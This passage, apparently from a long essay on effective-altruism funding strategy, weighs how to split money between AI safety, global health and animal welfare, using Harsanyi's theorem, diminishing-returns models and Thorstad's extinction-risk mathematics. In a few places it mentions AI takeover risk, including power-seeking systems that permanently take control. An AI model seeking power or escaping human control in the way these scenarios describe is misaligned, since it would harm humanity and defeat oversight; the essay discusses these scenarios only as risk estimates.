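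A theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955 helps to settle how much of this is right. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain it with two people, Ann and Bob, who are to receive fruit. The theorem has two premises:

- Ann's evaluations, Bob's evaluations and the overall moral evaluation all follow expected utility theory, which values a gamble at the expected value of its outcomes.
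- If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Suppose Ann and Bob could face either of two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them a coconut, which they like least. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has a 50% chance of an apple and Bob has a 50% chance of a strawberry. The tosses are equally good for each of them and therefore equally good overall.

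If we set the value of two coconuts at zero, the first toss is worth half the value of both people getting their fruit. The second is worth half the value of only Ann getting hers plus half the value of only Bob getting his. These totals are equal, so the value of both getting their fruit is the sum of the other two values. Each of those two values is the person's own utility multiplied by a fixed weight.

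The theorem is about people's well-being, but we can replace Ann and Bob with two worldviews. A funder who accepts the premises then ranks every way of spending the money by w₁U₁ + w₂U₂, where U₁ and U₂ are the utilities according to the two worldviews and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights. If each worldview values only its own cause, the equal-returns rule becomes w₁V₁′(x₁) = w₂V₂′(x₂). Because the weights are fixed, the same exchange rate applies to every grant in every year. The funder therefore acts as though it were maximizing a single function, even though Ngo is right that the worldviews don't have to agree on anything. Some philosophers reject a premise, for instance by applying the second one only to outcomes that are certain and not to gambles.

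Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. A funder who weights two worldviews equally and a funder who weights one of them ten billion times more heavily can both be efficient. Within a single year, if each worldview assigns value only to its own cause, every split is efficient as long as the funder spends the money in each bucket well, because doing better by one worldview means doing worse by the other. Someone who thinks AI risk should get nearly all the money therefore has to argue for particular weights, because inefficiency alone doesn't support that conclusion.

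Sempere accepts that trade between worldviews could produce an exchange rate, but he dislikes negotiated rates. He calls them "dangling" because they depend on arbitrary things such as who negotiates more stubbornly. Ngo replied that a utility function has no natural unit, so we often settle conflicts between people by voting instead of looking for a common measure.

### When the exchange rate should move

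Harsanyi's fixed weights also depend on everyone assigning the same probabilities. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, work out what happens when people disagree about the facts. In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get 20 units of utility from half of it and 30 from all of it. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, so both prefer this arrangement to the 20 they would get from an even split.

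To carry out the plan, the robot has to change the weights after it sees the cake. It multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person assigned to what it saw. If the weights start out equal and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes nine times Bob's. Giving her the whole cake is then worth 9 × 30 = 270, while splitting it equally is worth 9 × 20 + 1 × 20 = 200.

So a changing exchange rate isn't always a mistake, because it may come from settling a bet that both sides wanted to make. In 2018 Open Philanthropy imagined a deal roughly like this. Long-termist buckets would get more than their original share if the risk of civilization's permanent collapse rose above some level, and near-termist buckets would get more if it fell below another level.

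Such deals need a test that both sides trust. Ngo worried that the people responsible for AI risk might become more alarmed every year and keep borrowing from the farm animal budget, promising to repay the money once they were less alarmed. The buckets exist partly to protect the other worldviews in case the AI worldview is completely wrong. He thought concrete predictions made in advance could solve the problem, but that developing them would take a lot of new intellectual work. Sempere found refusing to lend unappealing too, because the funder then gives up more and more risk reduction, by the AI worldview's estimate, for each additional year of good life for a farmed animal.

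It is also unclear how far the cake example applies to a foundation, because Alice and Bob are different people, while the same two funders own all of the buckets. If Tuna and Moskovitz share one set of beliefs about the facts and are uncertain only about morality, the weights should stay fixed. But a worldview mixes factual and moral beliefs, so it is hard to say whether their uncertainty is only moral.

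### Where Coefficient Giving applies the rule

Coefficient Giving already follows the equal-returns rule within global health. Open Philanthropy published an abstract that named "equalizing marginal philanthropic returns" as a key framework for that portfolio. Coefficient Giving's estimate of λ is its *funding bar*, the lowest cost-effectiveness at which it still makes a grant.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving lowered this bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, a dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. For a health grant, this means saving a year of healthy life for $100, up from $50 under the old bar. GiveWell uses different units and had lowered its own bar from 8x to 6x earlier in the year. Coefficient Giving's 1,000x converts to about 4.5x in GiveWell's units, so a grant at GiveWell's bar did about a third more good per dollar than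 one at Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving wrote that letting the bars differ would be "leaving impact on the table", because it could do more good without spending more by moving money to wherever the bar was higher.

This was the most important reason for sending so much of the extra money to GiveWell. Coefficient Giving also thinks that GiveWell's returns fall more slowly than its own as spending rises, so GiveWell's share is more sensitive to changes in the bar. The allocation rose almost sixfold, to $1 billion, when the bar fell by half. For comparison, GiveWell committed $418 million in grants from all its donors in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026). Earlier, when the bar had risen to roughly 2,100x, Berger and Oehlsen (2023) announced $100 million a year for GiveWell's recommendations, down from $350 million the year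 before.

The comparison behind these decisions is rough. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) describes how researchers at the two organisations scored samples of each other's grants. They nearly agreed about GiveWell's grants, but Coefficient Giving rated its own grants roughly three times as high as GiveWell did. Coefficient Giving gave both teams equal weight and chose a "fudge factor" of 1.6, up from 1.18. This change and a higher estimate of how much of GiveWell's benefit comes through health made GiveWell's recommendations look 44% better than before. The figures helped to direct hundreds of millions of dollars, although Coefficient Giving warned against taking them literally and GiveWell puts less weight on them.

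Even inside this bucket, the two people who explained the decisions disagree about diversification. Alexander Berger thinks GiveWell's grants, which are safer and better supported by evidence than most of Coefficient Giving's own, have some additional value as a modest form of worldview diversification. His colleague Otis Reid thinks the comparison of returns already captures the grants' benefits. In December Berger said he would see this additional value even if the grants were not quite as cost-effective, which amounts to accepting slightly unequal returns for variety.

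### Why stop at the edge of the bucket?

If using different funding bars within global health reduces total impact, a critic can ask why using different bars for global health and AI doesn't. Open Philanthropy explicitly used a single framework for human outcomes within global health and wellbeing, but worldview diversification for farm animals and the far future. It also said it was an open question whether to recognise several worldviews within global health.

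One defence is that estimates across causes are too poor to use. Sempere agrees that they are poor, and thinks estimation is fairly advanced for global health, only beginning for animal welfare and "very rudimentary" for speculative longtermist work. He proposes improving the estimates, which he guesses would cost less than $10 million. I doubt that money is the main obstacle. Open Philanthropy had already published an extensive report on which animals matter morally, and its author wasn't comfortable publishing even his roughest guesses at their relative weights. A funder could still usefully average estimates for health grants that differed threefold, but when worldviews differ by a factor of 10,000 or more about how much hens matter, the result depends almost entirely on how the average is taken.

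Michael St. Jules, another commenter, argued that Sempere's proposal assumes away most of the problem, since there may be no uncontroversial scale for comparing moral theories. He also thought Sempere had blurred the difference between a worldview and a cause. Sempere had imagined a world with only one koala left, where the animal bucket's whole budget goes to it. But Open Philanthropy's bucket is animal-inclusive. People who hold that worldview also care about humans, and would spend the money on them once that did more good. Sempere conceded this. Some comparison between causes therefore already happens inside each bucket, at the exchange rate implied by its worldview.

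Berger gives a different reason for stopping. In remarks quoted in *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification*, he says that the internal logic of many causes can be compelling and "a little bit totalizing", and that a funder might not be ready to commit fully to it. This explains why he wants a limit, but not where he would set it.

Open Philanthropy's best example against a single scale compares helping hens with helping people. Suppose cage-free campaigns improve 1,000 chicken-years per dollar, and the funder values a chicken-year at 0.5% of a human one. A dollar then does as much good as improving 5 human years, while GiveWell's charities need $500 to improve one. Suppose also that a new treatment for a rare disease would improve 2 million human years for $1 million, or 2 per dollar. That is 1,000 times better than the usual health grant, but a funder using a single scale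 would still give it nothing, because the campaigns do the equivalent of 5 per dollar. Karnofsky thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding the treatment anyway. Under what he called the "outlier opportunities" principle, a funder should give up a modest, ordinary amount of good as judged by one worldview to do a huge and unusual amount as judged by another.

I share the intuition that the treatment is worth funding, but funding it doesn't require buckets. At a fixed exchange rate, it makes sense if a human year is worth more than 500 chicken-years, rather than the funder's original estimate of 200. At a rate of 1,000, the funder would pay for the treatment and spend the rest on the campaigns. Two equal buckets would instead give half the money to ordinary health grants, which cost $500 per human year. If returns don't diminish, that split is efficient only when a human year is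 worth exactly 500,000 chicken-years, which is 2,500 times the funder's estimate.

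## Whether diminishing returns justify a split

If each dollar did as much good as the one before, a donor maximizing expected value would give everything to the cause with the highest expected return, however uncertain the estimate. *Statistical foundations for worldview diversification* proves this by showing that the expected good would then be a linear function of the shares given to each cause, which is largest when one cause gets everything. With diminishing returns, a split can have a higher expected value, and Karnofsky used this argument to defend one in 2016.

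### Ten worldviews, one of them five times better

In a footnote to his post, Karnofsky imagined a funder choosing between ten worldviews. Spending $Y on any of nine of them does an amount of good X, and spending $Y on the tenth does 5X. Spending $10Y on a single worldview does only twice as much good as spending $Y on it. A funder with $10Y who spends it all on the best worldview therefore does 2 × 5X = 10X of good. Spending $Y on each of the ten does 5X + 9X = 14X, which is 40% more.

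But the funder can do better than an even spread. To find the best division, we need a whole curve, not just two points on it. The simplest curve that fits his assumption is a·x^α, where x is the money spent, a measures how good the cause is, and 10^α = 2, so α ≈ 0.30. On this curve, the funder should give about 53% of the money to the best worldview and 5.3% to each of the others, for a total of about 15.7X.

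So on Karnofsky's numbers, nearly half the budget should go to worldviews only a fifth as good as the leader, in large part because there are nine of them, each with its own cheap early opportunities. Coefficient Giving now works with four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and an animal-inclusive one. If one is five times as good as each of the other three, it should get 77% of the budget. If it had only one rival, also a fifth as good, it should get 91%.

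### How the split depends on the gap

The general formula follows from the equal-returns rule. The marginal value of a dollar in cause i is α·aᵢ·xᵢ^(α−1). Setting this equal across causes gives

xᵢ ∝ aᵢ^(1/(1−α)).

With α ≈ 0.30, the exponent is about 1.43, so a cause's share grows faster than its advantage. A cause that is five times as good as another should get about ten times as much money.

With logarithmic returns, aᵢ·log xᵢ, marginal value falls faster. Each doubling of a cause's funding adds the same amount of good, so the marginal value is aᵢ/xᵢ, and the best split gives each cause a share proportional to its aᵢ.

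The table gives the better cause's share when there are two causes. The last column instead shows how much yearly spending on the better cause would eliminate its advantage, on Karnofsky's curve, if the rival had constant returns. Karnofsky thought cash transfers to poor households came close to having constant returns. The calculation starts with the better cause getting $1 billion a year and its next dollar having the advantage in the first column.

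| Advantage of the better cause | Its share, Karnofsky's curve | Its share, logarithmic returns | Yearly spending that closes the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 73% | 67% | $2.7 billion |
| 5-fold | 91% | 83% | $10 billion |
| 10-fold | 96% | 91% | $27 billion |
| 100-fold | 99.9% | 99% | $730 billion |
| 1,000-fold | 99.995% | 99.9% | $20 trillion |

Giving a large share to a second cause is therefore efficient only if it is close in value to the first. On Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate, AI is 4,000 times as cost-effective as malaria nets, and the nets would get about $7,000 of each billion dollars. Even that sum is partly an artefact of the two curves. Both assume that the first dollar given to any cause does infinite good, so every cause gets some money. In reality, the first dollar does a finite amount of good, and the right share for nets could be zero.

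On its current page about worldview diversification, Coefficient Giving repeats Karnofsky's concession that a large enough gap defeats this defence, but says it doesn't believe it faces one, because worldviews often have no common scale. Without one, though, we can't call the causes close in value either, so the expected-value defence can't be made. Coefficient Giving does treat the lack of a common scale as the more compelling argument. It offers diminishing returns as a reason that would still apply if the values could be compared, but that reason doesn't apply against a critic who compares the causes and finds that they differ in value by a factor of 4,000.

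### What happens if the estimates are wrong

Another of Karnofsky's footnotes changes the example to allow for error in the funder's estimates. Suppose that one of the ten worldviews does 1,000X and another does nothing, and the funder doesn't know which ones they are. Spreading the money then yields at least 1,008X, while backing the apparent best yields an expected 208X. Diversifying now looks nearly five times as good as backing the apparent best, up from 1.4 times in the original example.

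This works because he allows for error equally across worldviews, giving each the same 10% chance of being the one worth 1,000X. The apparent best is then worth 0.1 × 1,000X + 0.8 × 5X = 104X in expectation, and each of the others is worth 0.1 × 1,000X + 0.8 × X = 100.8X. The fivefold gap has shrunk to about 3%, so the funder should spread the money. A critic who thinks the thousandfold upside belongs to AI in particular, because the future of humanity is at stake there, won't accept giving every worldview the same 10% chance.

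Suppose that returns are logarithmic, that exactly one cause will turn out to matter, and that every cause would matter equally if it were the one. A funder maximizing expected value would then divide the money in proportion to the probabilities, so a cause with a 40% chance of being the right one would get 40%. Coefficient Giving says that it generally allocates money by how credible it finds each worldview, which would maximize expected value in this case. But this holds only when the stakes are equal. If AI has a 10% chance of being the cause that matters, global health has the other 90%, and AI would matter 1,000 times as much, the best shares are in the ratio 100 to 0.9, which gives AI 99.1% of the money.

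### The 2016 forecast and the 2026 budget

Karnofsky also thought that for causes such as farm animal welfare and AI risk, tens of millions of dollars a year over the next decade or so could probably fund the best opportunities, help the field grow and attract other funders. He expected strongly diminishing returns from giving much more. At the time, Open Philanthropy could afford every grant that met its standards, so paying for bed nets didn't stop it from making any AI grant it wanted, although it could have saved the money for later AI grants.

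Coefficient Giving now expects to commit over $1 billion to AI in a year. If the steep part of the curve began at $30 million and the curve hasn't moved since, the $1 billion would do only about 2.9 times as much good as the $30 million did, and its last dollar would do about a twelfth as much good as the last dollar of the $30 million.

The people making the grants are more optimistic. Coefficient Giving wrote in September that it was finding many exciting opportunities in AI safety and biosecurity, and that it would keep scaling as long as this continued. Of all the grants over $20 million it had made for global catastrophic risks, most came in 2026. Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, is to get more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is to get $68 million over three years. This is more than double what it received in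 the previous four, or at least 2.7 times as much per year, and Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. Epoch, at least, seems able to grow about as fast as its grant, though tripling its capacity doesn't mean it will do three times as much good.

We should be careful with this evidence, because a funder that has decided to spend more will usually find something to spend it on, and its staff have good reason to be enthusiastic about what they chose. Coefficient Giving treats the dollar figures as only a proxy and says it puts impact ahead of moving money.

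Still, the most likely explanation is that the curve has moved. Karnofsky was describing a field with few organisations, and he expected the early money to make it larger. Researchers also now have much more capable systems to study. His threshold was probably reasonable for 2016 and is out of date by a factor of ten or more. But even if the curve hadn't moved, a twelvefold fall would reduce a 4,000-fold lead to about 340-fold, which is still far too large to justify a large split.

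### What limits the spending now

Coefficient Giving says that the main thing preventing it from having more impact is staff time. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimated that there are 30 to 60 people in the world who do this work. If they direct $1 billion a year between them, each is responsible for $17 million to $33 million. According to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, the shortage means that much of the new money might take years to deploy. (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours, and both are trying to recruit grantmakers.)

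Good projects are also scarce in some areas. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving's staff write that they haven't received good applications for many critical gaps. Filling these gaps means working out what should exist and finding someone to run it, which takes far more staff time per dollar than judging applications. They closed an open call for proposals to free up that time, although they would have preferred to keep it open as well. Peter Favaloro, who made technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy, said in an online comment that a lack of grantmakers had held back the work, but that he and his colleagues had also been somewhat surprised by how few excellent, ready projects they found when they looked for ones they were missing.

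But the number of good projects isn't fixed. In *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking*, a Coefficient Giving grantmaker says they spend most of their time trying to get better proposals, by writing calls for specific research, pitching ideas to promising researchers and steering applicants towards more ambitious plans. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety initiatives, is an attempt to do this on a larger scale.

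Returns therefore probably fall steeply as spending increases within a single year, and much more gently if the increase is spread over several. If a donor gave Coefficient Giving another $1 billion to spend by the end of the year, most of it would go to things the staff had already passed over. Given three years, they could hire more grantmakers and help start new organisations.

The rejected proposals are harder to interpret. Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many, "even good ones", so that it can prioritize its most important bets. If it rejects them because nobody has time to investigate them, more money alone won't get them funded. If it rejects them because they are less valuable than what it already supports, returns have started to fall. They could still be much better than bed nets, and a critic could ask why a funder should turn down a good AI proposal to pay for a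 health grant rather than another AI proposal.

Some spending can grow without much more staff time. Approving $10 million for computing power takes little longer than approving $1 million, and Coefficient Giving encourages grantees to ask for larger compute budgets and for salaries high enough to compete for top talent. Higher pay does less good when it goes to people who would have done the same work anyway. Donors could spend enormous sums on compute if AI systems became good at safety research, but current systems may not be good enough yet. The blogger Zvi reported in November, in *AI #194*, that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, underperforms on safety research tasks.

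We would most like to know how much the last dollar lowers the risk, but little has been published on this. In global health, Coefficient Giving can put a price on quite speculative work. An analysis quoted by Zvi (2026), in *Giving Tuesday*, applies Coefficient Giving's 1,000x funding bar to the Jones Act, a century-old American shipping law. At that bar, it would be worth paying $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the law ten years early. A similar price for AI would let funders work out what to pay for a given cut in the probability of catastrophe. The blog Astral Codex Ten is trying to build something similar. In October, *Open Thread 456* asked people who know the field to assign values to about 80 possible accomplishments in AI safety. A second version asked them to predict the blog author's answers, which should help to separate real disagreement from noise. These values would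 help a funder compare AI grants with each other, but not with grants for malaria nets.

### When other donors fill the gap

Diminishing returns depend on all the money a cause receives, whoever gives it. Suppose AI is five times as good as global health on Karnofsky's curve, so that AI should get ten times as much money in total. A funder with $2 billion should give AI about $1.8 billion if there are no other donors. If others give AI $9 billion and global health nothing, the best total is $10 billion for AI and $1 billion for health, so the funder should split its $2 billion evenly. If they give AI $20 billion and health nothing, the funder should give all its money to health. An even split can therefore be right for one donor even when it would be badly wrong for the world as a whole. But if AI were 1,000 times as good, other donors would have to give it about $39 trillion before the funder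 should stop giving to AI.

No one expects that much, but the sums are large. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources of charitable money that depend on the share price:

- Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, worth about $74 billion at the $87.64 closing price on 23 November. It has no timetable for giving the money away.
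- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, by TechCrunch's estimate. Anthropic matches these pledges, three for one for longer-serving staff and one for one for newer ones, which would add about $53 billion at $95 a share.
- The seven co-founders' pledges are separate. Anthropic's filing for the listing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and they aren't legally binding.

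The fund and the matched employee pledges together were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and about $144 billion a few days later.

Only some of this money will go to AI safety. The fund is meant for research and activities that increase AI's benefits to humanity, and its first commitment was $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. The employees choose their own charities, and their money will probably go to groups connected with effective altruism and AI safety, according to UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays TechCrunch's interviews. If a tenth of the $76 billion in employee pledges and matches went to AI safety over five years, it would add about $1.5 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving spent on the field in 2024 and 2025 combined.

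That money will take a while to arrive. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Shares can then sit in donor-advised funds, charitable accounts with no yearly payout requirement. The head of one philanthropic organisation also told the Associated Press that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

OpenAI's money has begun to arrive as well. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the company, plans to give away $1 billion across all its causes in 2026. Perhaps a quarter of this will go to what it calls AI resilience, which covers model safety but also cybersecurity, biosecurity and AI's effects on young people. Berger projects that AI wealth will add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if both companies go public, according to *AI safety's funding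 wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026).

New donors may also leave some kinds of AI work unfunded. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* suggests that groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful systems, are unlikely to get much of Anthropic's money. A funder with no stake in the AI companies might do the most good by making the grants that those companies' employees won't. This is a reason for Coefficient Giving to change what it funds within AI, but only a weak reason to leave AI for another cause.

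### Saving instead of spending elsewhere

Steeply diminishing returns are a reason to spread money over time before spreading it across causes. If the best AI projects for this year already have enough money, a donor who accepts the maximizing argument can save the money and spend it on AI next year instead of funding bed nets. On Karnofsky's curve, spending $10 billion in one year does twice as much good as spending $1 billion in one year. Spending $1 billion a year for ten years does ten times as much good as spending it for one year, if the opportunities renew each year.

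A dollar saved for a year does (1 + r) × q × m times as much good as a dollar spent on AI now. Here r is the investment return, q is the probability that the money can still make a difference in a year, and m is the marginal value of AI spending next year divided by its marginal value now. With a 7% return and q at 80%, saving does more good only if m is above about 1.17. If new donors triple the money in the field and nothing else changes, m is only 0.46 on Karnofsky's curve, and the saved dollar does about 40% as much good as one spent today.

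This is roughly why Coefficient Giving is hurrying. It argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they get now is worth more than money they get in two years. Jeff Kaufman, who runs a project to detect new pandemics, reasoned similarly in December 2025, according to Transformer. If a lot of money will soon reach the charities you care about, your own dollars do more good if you give them before it arrives.

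But if a dollar spent on AI now does 4,000 times as much good as a dollar spent on nets, a dollar saved for AI would still do about 1,600 times as much good after losing 60% of its value by waiting. The case for spending on AI quickly is therefore a reason not to save the money, but it doesn't justify giving to another cause.

The savings could also lose their value. Austin Chen, who founded a small platform for AI safety grants, asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value within two years. He published the questions for the EA Forum's Funding Strategy Week in November. One commenter reported getting an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and other large funders are heavily exposed to AI.

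Another comment on his list was that this may not matter much, because money for AI safety would be worth much less if AI stalled. That seems right for the AI budget. Someone saving to reduce AI risk can reasonably hold assets that do well when AI advances quickly, because that is when the money is most needed. Those assets are a poor way to save for fighting malaria, which will kill as many children whether or not AI companies do well.

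Time is the harder limit on saving. In November METR, which measures what AI systems can do, published a report on how much AI is speeding up its own development, and many people shortened their forecasts sharply. According to Zvi, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo now has a baseline scenario in which AI begins to improve itself explosively in 2027, and the safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover" within 6 to 12 months. Zvi thinks people have shortened their forecasts too much, and advises being prepared for the world to look mostly normal in 2029.

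Very short timelines raise the value of spending now, but they can also leave a large funder with more money than it can spend on AI safety in time. Suppose Tuna and Moskovitz have about $20 billion, AI safety can usefully absorb $2 billion a year from them, and the danger will be settled within three years. They could spend $6 billion on AI risk and give the other $14 billion to health and farm animals without taking anything away from the AI work. On these assumptions most of the money should go to other causes, even though the first dollars spent on AI risk do thousands of times more good.

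But diminishing returns can justify a split against a 4,000-fold lead only if the next dollar for AI does less than 1/4,000 as much good as the dollars before it. That is hard to believe while Coefficient Giving is still rejecting good proposals and its grantees could use more computing power. If the lead is only fivefold, the next dollar has to do less than a fifth as much good, which a shortage of grantmakers could easily cause.

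## How much a small cut in extinction risk is worth

Greaves and MacAskill get AI safety's 4,000-fold advantage over malaria nets by multiplying a small cut in risk by 10¹⁴ future lives. This assumes that humanity will last about 10,000 more centuries if it survives AI. If something else will probably kill everyone a few centuries later, preventing a catastrophe now saves far fewer lives. This section assumes that spending on AI safety does lower the risk, though that can be doubted.

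### One century's risk and one century's value

David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* (2023) starts from a simple model by Toby Ord. Every century of human life has the same value v, and in every century humanity has the same probability r of going extinct, after which nothing of value happens. The probability of surviving i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

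At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only 4v. At 0.1%, it is worth 999v.

Now suppose a funder removes a fraction f of this century's risk and has no effect on later centuries. The probability of surviving this century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything afterwards, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore

f × r × v/r = f × v.

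Removing 1% of this century's extinction risk is worth 1% of a century, and removing all of it is worth one century. These values are the same whether the risk is 20% or 0.1%, because a higher risk means there is more to remove but also that the survivors have a shorter expected future.

This is awkward for anyone who argues that AI safety matters so much because humanity is in great danger. It is even more awkward if a given sum of money lowers the risk by a fixed number of percentage points instead of a fixed fraction. Cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth 0.5v if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 0.005v if it is 20%.

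Thorstad also tries more generous assumptions. If the value of a century grows with the cube of time, as it might if people settled space in every direction at a steady speed, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 60.5v when the risk is 20% per century and 75 million v when it is 0.2%. So growth can produce astronomical values, but mainly for people who think the risk is already low. Without growth, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth in every century at once gains only five-ninths of a century's value.

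### If the danger passes

Many people who think the risk is high expect it to fall later, as the time of perils hypothesis holds. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later one, surviving this century is worth 10,000v. Cutting this century's risk by 1%, from 20% to 19.8%, raises the chance of survival by 0.2 percentage points, so the gain is 0.002 × 10,000v = 20v. If the risk instead stayed at 20% in every century, the gain would be 0.01v, which is 2,000 times less.

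The fall also has to come soon. If there are N dangerous centuries, people have to survive the other N − 1 as well, and the gain is

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V,

where V is the value of the future once the risk has fallen. The first term is never more than f × v, so any astronomical value has to come from the second. For a funder who removes 1% of this century's 20% risk, the formula gives:

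| Risk per century after the fall | 1 dangerous century | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2v | 0.16v | 0.09v | 0.04v | 0.01v | 0.01v |
| 0.1% | 2v | 1.6v | 0.8v | 0.3v | 0.04v | 0.01v |
| 0.01% | 20v | 16v | 8.2v | 2.7v | 0.3v | 0.01v |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on getting through it. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway, and would do better to spend the money on enjoying the time left.

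If extinction risk stays at 0.01% per century, humanity can expect to last about 10,000 centuries, the length Greaves and MacAskill use in their restricted estimate. Even their most cautious estimate of the future's size therefore depends on a very low long-run risk. Anyone who also thinks the risk is high today has to explain why it will fall.

### Why the risk might fall

Going from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold drop. Thorstad examines three explanations for a drop this large and finds them all inconclusive.

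Carl Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wise enough to handle its technology. Thorstad replies that they give few details, and that the improvements we can foresee are too small. For example, governments now care mostly about their own citizens' safety, while the government of a united world would care about everyone's. But a government that already answers to 5% of humanity would then answer to at most 20 times as many people, so reducing the risk would become at most 20 times as important to it.

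Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that as people get richer, additional consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a society that allocates its resources well will move workers and researchers into safety. Under some conditions, this drives the risk towards zero. According to a comment on the forum post *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, the result depends mainly on assuming that safety research lowers the risk exponentially and fast. Thorstad considers Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best available. But in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, whereas the danger from AI and engineered viruses comes from technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a method for pushing asteroids away from Earth could push one towards it. And countries may not allocate their resources well, because each would rather let the others pay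 for safety.

Ord puts the existential risk from all natural causes over the next century at 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk as a whole. Settling other planets would protect us from natural risks such as asteroids and volcanoes, but a colony on Mars would do little against a hostile AI that had already taken over Earth.

Thorstad sets aside a fourth explanation, that safely built AI would end the danger, because it raises questions he couldn't settle in one paper. Yet people who work on AI risk tend to rely on this explanation. In *Charting the precipice*, a report for Rethink Priorities, Bernard (2023) breaks their case into 18 premises. Some concern the danger now, such as whether AI systems will seek power and permanently take it from us. Others concern what happens if we avoid this. The safe AI must be able to prevent other catastrophes, including ones nobody has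 thought of, and must stop anyone from building a dangerous AI later. It must also stay safe indefinitely and never fall into the wrong hands. The remaining premises concern whether the future will be good and whether we should add up the value of future lives.

This argument has an advantage over the other three because it describes something that could lower the risk quickly and by a large factor. Anyone who fears that AI could overpower all of humanity must expect it to be extremely capable, so they can't easily claim that a safe version would be too weak to detect an engineered virus. But the defence would have to stop every attack. Bernard also asks how much freedom people would have to give up, since stopping every dangerous project could require constant surveillance. People might refuse, and the danger would continue even though the technology to end it existed.

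To show how uncertain the whole case is, Bernard multiplies the probabilities of its premises. If each of the 18 premises independently has a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.56%. That chance of gaining 20v adds about 0.11v to the value of the funder's 1% cut, or eleven times what the cut is worth under constant risk. If each premise has a 50% chance, the chance that all are true falls to 0.00038%, and the possible gain adds almost nothing.

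These probabilities are likely too low because, as Bernard acknowledges, the premises are not independent and some may not be necessary. For example, an AI that can prevent pandemics is also more likely to be able to stop a rival AI. If the chance of the fall in risk is 10%, the cut is worth about 2v, which is 200 times its value under constant risk. So even if a funder thinks the danger will probably never pass, most of the value of AI safety can come from the chance that it will.

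### Thorstad's three corrections

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2024) argues that longtermists often make three errors when they calculate the value of reducing existential risk.

One mistake is to confuse the risk over humanity's whole future with the risk in a single century. Bostrom's calculation for a billion years on Earth used a cut of 10⁻⁸ in the risk over the whole period. Even a cut that small requires the average risk to be no more than about 1 in 540,000 per century, because otherwise humanity's chance of surviving all ten million centuries would be below 10⁻⁸. A funder who lowers only this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ achieves far less.

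Longtermists also tend to leave out background risk, the danger from everything the funder isn't working on. Even if AI safety work succeeds completely, a pandemic could still kill everyone. The third error is to assume that the population will stay near the largest size that available resources could support. Demographers now expect the population to shrink eventually. If it falls from ten billion to one billion, later centuries lose nine-tenths of their value in a calculation that adds up lives.

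A commenter on the forum post *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* objected that these are empirical assumptions about risk and population, and that Thorstad had found nothing wrong with the moral mathematics, which is just an expected value calculation. This seems right, but a funder who puts the wrong risk into a correct formula still gets the wrong answer. In *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) also rejects Thorstad's claim that the corrections greatly weaken the case for reducing existential risk.

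### Effects that later events cancel

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), Christian Tarsney asks how long the benefit of preventing a catastrophe lasts. He compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would buy 10,000 years of healthy life. Research on preventing extinction would add a small amount p to the probability that an intelligent civilization exists a thousand years from now.

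That difference can stop mattering in two ways. A later catastrophe may destroy the civilization that the research saved. Or, if humanity has died out, another intelligent species may evolve or arrive from elsewhere and take its place. Tarsney assumes that such events happen at a constant rate r per year, so the probability that none has happened after t years is e^(−rt). If humanity stays on Earth and produces V years of healthy life each year, the research is worth

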